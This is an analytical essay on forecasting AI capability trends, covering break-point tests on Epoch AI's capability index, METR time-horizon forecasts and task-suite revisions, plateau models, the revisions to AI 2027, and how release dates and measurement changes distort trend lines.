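The six-month error covers all observations up to six months ahead, so the typical prediction reached only about three months ahead. Between the earliest cut-offs and April 2026, the four series also contain only two to four non-overlapping six-month periods, so one unusual half-year could decide the ranking.

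Errors that are too small to detect at six months can be large after three years. Suppose one curve rises by a constant 14 ECI points a year, while another starts at the same rate but its rate increases steadily by 3 points a year each year. The gap between them after *t* years is 1.5*t*² points. After six months the gap is 0.4 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After three years it is 13.5 points, almost a year of progress at the initial rate. A six-month backtest therefore gives almost no information about which of these two curves to use for 2029.

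In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected their version of the capability index three years ahead, to October 2028. Its frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They converted the projection to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that range match their conversion formula only if a week is counted as 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, with a range of about 11 to 126.

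The top of that range is more than 11 times the bottom, and the range reflects only uncertainty about the slope of a straight line, not the possibility that the trend will change. Ho and colleagues mention that a slowdown in computing power could slow the trend and that AI-assisted research could speed it up.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest across a known change, the arrival of the first reasoning models. A straight line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024, just before those models, underestimated progress over the next year. They call the miss slight and note that they chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible.

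Even so, a modest gap on their scale can mean a large difference in time horizon. They scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 in June 2024. Their estimated rate before the acceleration, 0.352 units a year, would give a forecast of 2.21 for GPT-5's release in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which by their conversion formula would make its time horizon about five times longer than forecast. The line in their backtest may have been steeper, since it included the fast months just before September.

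### Dating the change in the ECI

In a separate analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a single date at which the ECI's growth rate changed. The researchers extended the index back to December 2021 and found 17 models that had set a record. They tried 5,000 break dates, fitting two lines that met at each one. The fit was best with the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

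To judge whether the second line was worth having, they used two standard scores:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the data better. Lower scores are better. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and about 2.8 to the BIC.

| | One line (*k* = 2) | Two lines (*k* = 4) |
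|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Two lines with a break between them score better than a single line on both AIC and BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records, two lines scored better in 90% of the samples by AIC and about 80% by BIC. But the calculation counts the break date as only one parameter, despite the 5,000 dates tried. If the penalty for that search were raised by two parameters, BIC would favour a single line (50.4 against 52.7), while AIC would still favour the break (47.6 against 48.8).

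AIC and BIC use only the data that produced the fit. They correct for the tendency of extra parameters to match noise, but they don't test whether the trend continues past the last data point. An expanding window does test this, but it leaves less data for each fit. The April study used both methods, since BIC determined whether its piecewise curve included a break. Across the three indicators that had sped up, that curve predicted less accurately than the reasoning split.

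The break date is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI compared the trend with a break only to a single straight line, so a smooth acceleration might fit the data equally well.

Even the end of that interval comes before the first reasoning models, which were released in September 2024. The method may explain part of the gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so can't include a jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with slopes of 14.2 and 6.4 points a year respectively. The lines were about 4.7 points apart when o1-mini came out, so if extended backwards they cross 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September can therefore look like a change of slope in the spring.

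Non-reasoning models also improved faster from that spring. Their highest score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. The early scores are imprecise (GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide), but this suggests that reasoning was not the only thing that changed.

The rate of 15.5 points a year came from data that ended in December 2025, so scores from the first half of 2026 can test whether it persisted. Extrapolating from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.1 in November 2025 gives 161.7 for 9 June 2026 at that rate, and 157.7 at the old rate of 8.3. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, so the faster rate had persisted for about half a year. Epoch AI's later estimate, which includes these newer models, is only a little lower at 14 points a year.

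### Including the break date in the uncertainty

The slope after a break depends on where the break falls, so a forecast should allow for uncertainty in both. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. One separate AI agent writes and runs all the code. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much.

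Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They tried a break at every release date with at least three models on each side and measured how much better two lines fitted than one. The improvement was largest at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To account for having tried many dates, they ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand showed an improvement as large. They estimate that the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

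To calculate the interval on the recent rate, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the break date again each time. The break fell on 11 December in 48% of the samples and on the release of GPT-5.4, the following March, in another 20%. The table shows how the break date affects a forecast.

| Break date | 95% interval for the doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
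| Fixed at 11 December 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 months | 6-fold to 37-fold |
| Chosen again in every sample | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 5-fold to 133-fold |

The uncertainty grows mostly at the fast end. A later break leaves fewer models for estimating the slope. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than GPT-5.2 (0.21 against 0.28), so a line that starts there must rise further in less time. The wider interval still assumes that progress after the break follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

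When Jaffe and Sherburn varied other choices, the median doubling time always stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The break appeared least often when they removed the two newest models, but it still appeared in 82% of samples. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, although they did not test how well data from the earlier models would have predicted the newest models' performance.

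The choice of measure mattered much more. For the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares the final scores of models and experts and ignores computing time. It had no significant break (*p* = 0.12) and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14. This may be because the last hours of a run usually add little to the score, so a slightly higher score can correspond to many hours of computing. Extrapolating "research skill" from this benchmark will give very different forecasts depending on the measure.

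When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster, recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate AI research, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a pattern estimated from less than ten months of releases will continue for years.

### How soon an acceleration can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested whether forecasters could detect a change in trend soon after it happens, using artificial data in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores for these models, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted two lines with an unknown break date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was at least twice the slope before it.

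With moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also gave many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real case. After an alarm, the probability is

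0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

The acceleration would still probably not be real. The method detects accelerations quickly because it estimates the slope from only two or three months of models, which also causes false alarms. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that need further investigation.

On real data, the method found a break in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95. The threshold was 2, so the result did not count as a detection, even though the slopes are close to those in Epoch AI's break analysis. A slightly lower threshold would have detected the break, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

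### A plateau from the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's time horizons may soon level off. They treat a model's horizon *h* as the product of two technologies:

*h* = γ₁ · *b* · (1 + γ₂ · *r*)

Base capability, *b*, comes from larger models, better data and ordinary training. Reasoning capability, *r*, counts only for models trained to reason. Both follow logistic curves over time, so their growth slows after an inflection point at half the ceiling. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

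On this account, reasoning arrived just as gains in base capability were slowing, and the combined curve kept rising. Gains from reasoning will slow too, and progress will then level off unless a similarly large breakthrough follows. This is plausible because new technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, and developers had been training reasoning models for little more than a year. Anyone who expects exponential growth to continue is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues say that the data can't settle this.

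They also prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. In this simplified model, the growth rate can never rise, because the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards. In the more flexible version they fit to data, the reasoning term is added to 1, so the arrival of reasoning can raise the growth rate for a while, as the ECI and METR data both suggest it did.

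Ge and colleagues fitted the model to METR's results for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They estimate that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. They also fitted a single logistic curve and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

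Much of this disagreement may come from the different ways of measuring error. Ge and colleagues fitted the single curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its exponential trend to logarithms. A 10% error is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which has a time horizon of 162 minutes, but only about half a minute for GPT-4. When errors are measured in minutes, the shape of the curve therefore depends on a handful of recent models.

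| Curve | Average squared error, in minutes² |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are all in-sample, that their model has more parameters than METR's, and that the curves were not fitted to minimise the same error. The last problem greatly affects the errors in the table. With γ₂ close to zero, the version with two exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks, not to the horizons in the table. They chose the single logistic curve's parameters to minimise this error, which gives that curve an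 advantage. The ranking therefore provides little evidence about the shape of progress, and there is no expanding-window test.

Later data count strongly against the single logistic curve. METR's scores around its inflection point were about 100 minutes (91 for o3 in April 2025 and 110 for Grok 4 in July), so the curve's ceiling, which is twice that value, must be around 200. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR scored it at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. That score alone isn't decisive, because its interval extends down to 109 minutes, well below the ceiling. But the ECI record then rose by 9.4 points between November 2025 and June 2026, which is almost two more doublings of the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb. Ge and colleagues did say they fitted this curve to locate the inflection point, not to make accurate forecasts.

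The model with two technologies is harder to test so far, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, no later model had beaten the record Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. Claude Opus 5 came closest, scoring 161.6 in July. By the end of August the trend line had reached 165.0, but the 90% range for the next record started at 161.7, so Fable 5's score was still inside it. The 84 days between Fable 5's record and the date of the data were also fewer than the 104 days between o1 and the next record.

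A pause of that length is consistent with both a plateau and steady growth. Epoch AI's data also don't include Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which had higher compute multipliers than Opus 5 on TasteVal, although the intervals overlap widely.

The model implies a testable limit on how much time horizons can grow after 6 June 2026. By then, both technologies would have reached at least half their ceilings, so neither could more than double and the combined horizon would grow less than fourfold. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would pass that limit in late February 2027. METR's January suite can't reliably measure horizons that long, but a fourfold increase corresponds to about 10 ECI points, so a record ECI score of around 172 would be strong evidence against the forecast.

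## Dated forecasts compared with what followed

A forecast published before the outcome is stronger evidence than a backtest because the forecaster can't use the outcome to choose the method. Epoch AI could have done so when it chose which curves to backtest. Publishing first also keeps the forecaster from using hindsight to decide which indicator to score or how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

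Dated forecasts also have a selection problem, because people remember the ones that came true. If twenty forecasters each have an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and whoever is right will look skilled. METR's March 2025 forecast mostly avoids this problem because it was prominent before anyone knew whether it would come true.

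### METR's 2025 forecast after one year

In the first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 frontier models on 170 tasks and found that the models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. Extrapolating that trend, they expected it to reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They also thought growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. But when they excluded the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

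Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is a convenient starting point. It has a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later suite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little over eleven months later.

| Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6's release | When the forecast reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3 hours | March 2027 |
| 5 months | about 5 hours | August 2026 |
| 3 months | about 14 hours | January 2026 |

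METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the model arrived more than a year ahead of the seven-month trend. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month forecast still falls below that interval, while the five-month forecast is at its bottom edge and the three-month forecast is well inside it.

Going from 60 minutes to 12 hours in that time requires a doubling every 3.2 months. The ends of the interval correspond to doubling times of 4.9 and 1.9 months. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the long-run rate did not hold over this period, but it leaves the new rate uncertain by a factor of more than two.

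The top of the interval is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR can only bracket a model's ability if the suite also contains enough tasks that the model fails. The lower end is more informative. At five hours (300 minutes), it already exceeds the ceiling of about 200 minutes implied by the single logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

This result shows that the faster growth of 2024 lasted for about another year. It doesn't show that short windows generally forecast better than long ones, since one break around 2024 could explain the whole difference. Any rate estimated after that break would have predicted 2025 better than a rate averaged across it. If progress had returned to its old pace in 2025, the longer window would have given the better forecast. The forecast also reached only about as far ahead as the recent window was long, while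 METR's forecast of month-long tasks reached four to six years ahead.

An extrapolation that is correct for METR's tasks can still be wrong about work in general. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. He concludes that the trend provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

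Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by grading their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This supports extrapolating the rate of progress to somewhat messier work, but not the horizon. The test can't answer the whole objection, because even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

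### METR's update of November 2026

METR soon needed harder tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results for public models on a suite that includes such tasks.

The exponential trend continued, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

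These figures are a first test of the three rates that METR published in January. The forecasts in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and run to Astra's release a little over nine months later.

| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 24 hours |
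| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 48 hours |

A 40-hour working week falls between the forecasts from the two shorter windows, closer to the faster one. The forecast from the full record is too low by a factor of almost three. The new doubling time, about 110 days, also falls between the doubling times from the two shorter windows.

This test is rough, because "about a working week" is a round figure and comes from a different suite than the forecasts do. If the true figure on the old scale were 20 hours, the forecast based on the rate since 2023 would be the most accurate of the three. If it were 80 hours, all three forecasts would be too low.

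A forecast based on an even shorter window would have been much less accurate. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A doubling every two months from then on would have given a horizon of about 130 hours by early September, roughly three times too long.

Cotra's January forecast looks too low. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, and Astra reached her 80th percentile, about 40 hours, with almost four months of the year left. She had already changed her mind in March. She reported that, of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of fast progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

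Cotra had moved her forecast in the right direction but not far enough. The earlier shrinkage example gave a weight of 0.8 to a rate estimated from two years of data. Applying that weight to METR's rates since 2019 and since 2024 gives a doubling time of about 100 days and a September forecast of 38 hours. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because the weight came from an assumed variation in growth rates, but it suggests that she should have given more weight to two years of data.

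METR's original date range for month-long tasks also now looks too late, at least for tasks like those in its suite. A time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in spring 2027. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach that length in November 2027. Growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year for the earliest date in the range to be right.

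Models did much worse on the new tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that, in addition to failing at designing evaluations, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Slower progress on judgment would be unsurprising, because developers can't rely on automatic checks to train models for it. But one round of results can't show whether models are improving slowly at these tasks or quickly from a lower starting point.

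### A trend in computing power that did not last

An earlier extrapolation failed badly. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the computing power used in the largest training runs. As Kwa and colleagues recount, that computing power had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Amodei and Hernandez did not say when the trend would end, but warned against being confident that it would stop soon.

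The trend slowed almost at once. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. If the trend had continued, computing power would have grown more than 500-fold by May 2020, when the language model GPT-3 appeared. Published estimates put GPT-3 at no more than about twice AlphaGo Zero's computing power.

Epoch AI later gathered data on many more models, and in 2022 its researchers found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In 2024 they estimated that compute for the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, which means doubling every five to six months. Over eight years, doubling every 3.4 months would lead to roughly 800 to 5,000 times as much compute as growth at that pace.

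Part of the early growth came from a one-time change. AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of the series, trained on two graphics chips. Over the next few years developers learned to use hundreds or thousands of chips together. After that, they could sustain the same growth rate only by spending far more.

If the computing used in training kept doubling every 3.4 months, the cost would soon become impossible. Even with the price of computing halving every two years, the 2026 equivalent of a $1 million training run from 2018 would cost about $20 trillion. Ending the trend at AlphaGo Zero also made it steeper, because that system used an exceptional amount of computing for its time.

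This forecast was based on a window of about five years, more than twice as long as METR's window since 2024. It still went wrong when the driver of growth changed. A simple cost calculation in 2018 would have been a better way to anticipate that change than any test of how well the line fitted.

Nobody has found an equally clear limit for time horizons. Their growth sped up in 2024 even though growth in training compute did not. METR's study of Anthropic found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be major obstacles over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

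### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known recent group forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, so progress accelerates rather than continuing at a constant rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, this takes AI past the human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028.

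Kokotajlo's reputation rested partly on a 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with *AI 2027*, describes it as largely right. In two of the errors it lists, Kokotajlo predicted events too late. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not arrive. One good forecast is limited evidence of skill, because a less accurate one from 2021 would probably have been forgotten.

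The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario in February 2026 and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If the scenario is run at that pace from April 2025, AI passes the human level in about August 2028 instead of mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence in about the middle of 2029 instead of early 2028.

The authors have changed their expected dates several times, and the milestones differ, so the rows below are not a single series.

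| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Almost fully automated coding, in the group's model | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, in the group's model | July 2034 |
| February 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2029 to 2032 |
| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |

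*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) attributes the later dates the group gave in December 2025 to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that it had added to its model. Kokotajlo gave a simpler reason, that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* quotes him as saying that the group's own estimates had always been later than 2027, and that his was now around 2030. The scenario's dates were therefore never the group's central forecast, and scoring them as if they were would exaggerate the error.

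The reversal in November 2026 followed METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had expected AI to be able to take over AI research in about 2030 but moved his median to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He and his co-authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance. He now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all, according to a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

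The dates for these milestones haven't arrived, so only the pace of progress can be compared with the scenario. In 2025 progress was slower than in the scenario, but by October 2026 it was faster on one important measure. Extrapolating the two-thirds pace from February would have missed this change. However, the February grade covered many predictions, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up research at one company. Naam finds that on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, agents handle far shorter work than the scenario assumed.

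The evidence behind the November revision is also uncertain. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had recently progressed about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The figure could also be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further.

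If METR's estimate is right, other informed forecasters were too cautious as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. He argues that they should have reacted sooner, since Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. It was reasonable to hesitate, though, because that figure was the company's own.

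### Expert panels

Large panels of experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were far off, though one question can't measure a panel's accuracy, and AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics.

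Most panel forecasts concern events decades away, so for now researchers can only track how the forecasts change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

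A well-calibrated panel should be about as likely to move its date later as earlier. A 13-year move in one year suggests that the first answer was too late, but it doesn't prove that the second is better. Different phrasings of the same question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The two dates above are 69 years apart, although machines that could do every task better than people could presumably automate all labour.

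Sarma and colleagues also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider this agreement a stronger signal than any one method. That would be true if the methods were independent, but forecasters watch the same models and read the same charts. The AI Futures team named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their November revision, so an error in that report would affect all their forecasts at once.

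Whether a forecast was too fast or too slow seems to depend on what the forecaster assumed. Those who expected capability to grow at about its long-run rate have mostly been too slow since 2024. *AI and Compute* was too fast because costs grew with the trend. *AI 2027* was too fast in its first year, even though METR's time horizons were growing faster than their old trend, because it had predicted even faster growth. A forecaster who only corrects for the last error can easily make the opposite one, as the AI Futures Project may have done in December 2025.

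### Release dates and missing models

METR plots each model at its public release date, which the company chooses, so a change in release timing can make a steady trend look broken. If the doubling time is *D* days, a delay of *d* days puts a model *d*/*D* doublings below the trend. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 90-day delay puts a model 0.7 doublings below the trend, or a factor of 1.6, even if its abilities match the forecast.

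A release delay changes the slope of the trend only if it differs between models, and the effect is larger in a short window. Suppose a forecaster compares the first and last models in a one-year window, and the last comes out 90 days late. A year of progress is spread over 455 days, so the estimated doubling time rises from 131 days to 163. In a four-year window, the same delay raises it only to 139 days.

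OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can matter. OpenAI first presented o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3's horizon was about an hour and a half, compared with one hour for Sonnet. This put o3 above the seven-month trend and looked like an acceleration.

Now suppose METR had tested o3 in December and dated it then. OpenAI had introduced the o1 series 98 days earlier, and o1's horizon was about 40 minutes. Extrapolating the jump from 40 to 90 minutes gives about 4.6 hours by early May 2025. No public model came close, so progress would have seemed to stall. Neither conclusion is reliable, because each depends on only two models. The o3 that OpenAI presented in December also seems to have been a different model from the one it released, so the December test might have given another score.

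Late testing can mislead in a similar way. METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after its release and may skip some models entirely. A flat stretch at the end of the chart can therefore mean only that METR has not yet tested the strongest recent model. If METR tests the model later, it plots the result at the original release date, which can turn an apparent plateau back into steady growth. Anyone scoring a forecast should check which models METR had not tested at the time of scoring.

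Unreleased models raise the same issue for Anthropic's apparent acceleration. Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that there were three of these, all better than any public model. According to thezvi, the public models alone could support an argument for a one-off rise at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, so whether the rate has changed lastingly depends largely on three models that outsiders can't test.

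Adding unreleased models can also create a false acceleration if they are dated differently from the rest. Suppose a company always takes 90 days to release a finished model, and a chart dates its older models by release and its newest by completion. A year of progress then appears to take 275 days, a false speed-up of 1.33 times. The delay would have to be almost six months to produce an apparent speed-up of 1.9 times, so mixed dating is unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's acceleration, though it could explain much of a smaller one.

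## Changes in the tests themselves

Changes in tests, like release dates, can bend a trend line. Researchers change their tests because models become too capable for them or because tasks turn out to contain errors. Measured progress can then speed up or slow down even if no AI model has changed.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. METR's comparison gives scores on both suites for seven models.

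| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about an hour, hardly changed. Lower estimates fell and higher ones rose, so the same models now span more doublings. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024.

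When a test suite changes, most of the resulting change in the trend can come from the scores of older models. A line drawn through only the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 151 days on the new one. About four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model, scoring lower on the new suite.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, treated the faster estimates as the update's most relevant news and took them to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. If the new suite is better, as METR believes, the update is a good reason to revise the estimated rate for the whole period since 2023. It isn't evidence that AI progress sped up after METR's previous estimate.

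METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this seems to have had little effect. When it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

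The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but METR kept 155 of the old ones, so this result is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

### A mistake in the curve-fitting

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model. The fit had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every AI model's success curve too shallow (METR, 2026). A strong model solves most of the tasks, so a shallower curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length, giving a longer horizon. For weak models, the error tended to shorten the horizon.

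The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had made growth look slightly too fast. A mistake like this distorts a forecast more when the trend is fitted to a shorter period. Suppose a correction lowers the last model's horizon by 20% and leaves the first model's unchanged. A doubling time of 89 days, calculated from those two models alone, rises to 93 days if they were released two years apart and to 106 days if they were released six months apart.

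### What a stretched scale does to a joined series

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured how far the new METR suite stretches the old scale. The method is to take models with scores on both versions and fit a line:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* · log₂(old horizon)

If *b* is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and does not change the doubling time. If *b* is above 1, each doubling on the old scale becomes *b* doublings on the new one, so the growth rate is *b* times as high. Costa used seven models and estimated *b* at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

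Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 gives 137 days since 2023 and 90 days since 2024, close to METR's 131 and 89, so the stretch in the scale is enough to explain most of the difference between the two versions. The same line fitted to the table above has a slope of about 1.26. The 1.206 estimate may be smaller because Costa collected the scores in August, after METR's correction had lowered the recent ones.

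If someone joined the two versions, using old scores up to a certain date and new scores afterwards, steady progress of 2.2 doublings a year on the old scale would appear to speed up to 2.7 at the join. A statistical test for breaks might detect this change, but no one could tell from the scores alone that it came from switching versions.

METR's series since 2019 contains such a join, because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth since 2023 was 1.18 times as fast as growth over the full record on the old suite, but it is 1.50 times as fast in the joined series. If the stretch applied equally to the early models, the full-record doubling time would be about 162 days instead of 196.5. That assumption is a guess, since none of the seven linked models is as weak as those three. Even with the shorter doubling time, the long-run forecast for September 2026 would have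 been about 18 hours instead of 14, still below the roughly 40-hour tasks that the latest models could do.

The link between the old and new scales is uncertain. A doubling time of 165 days on the old scale could correspond to anything from 119 to 162 days on the new one (95% interval).

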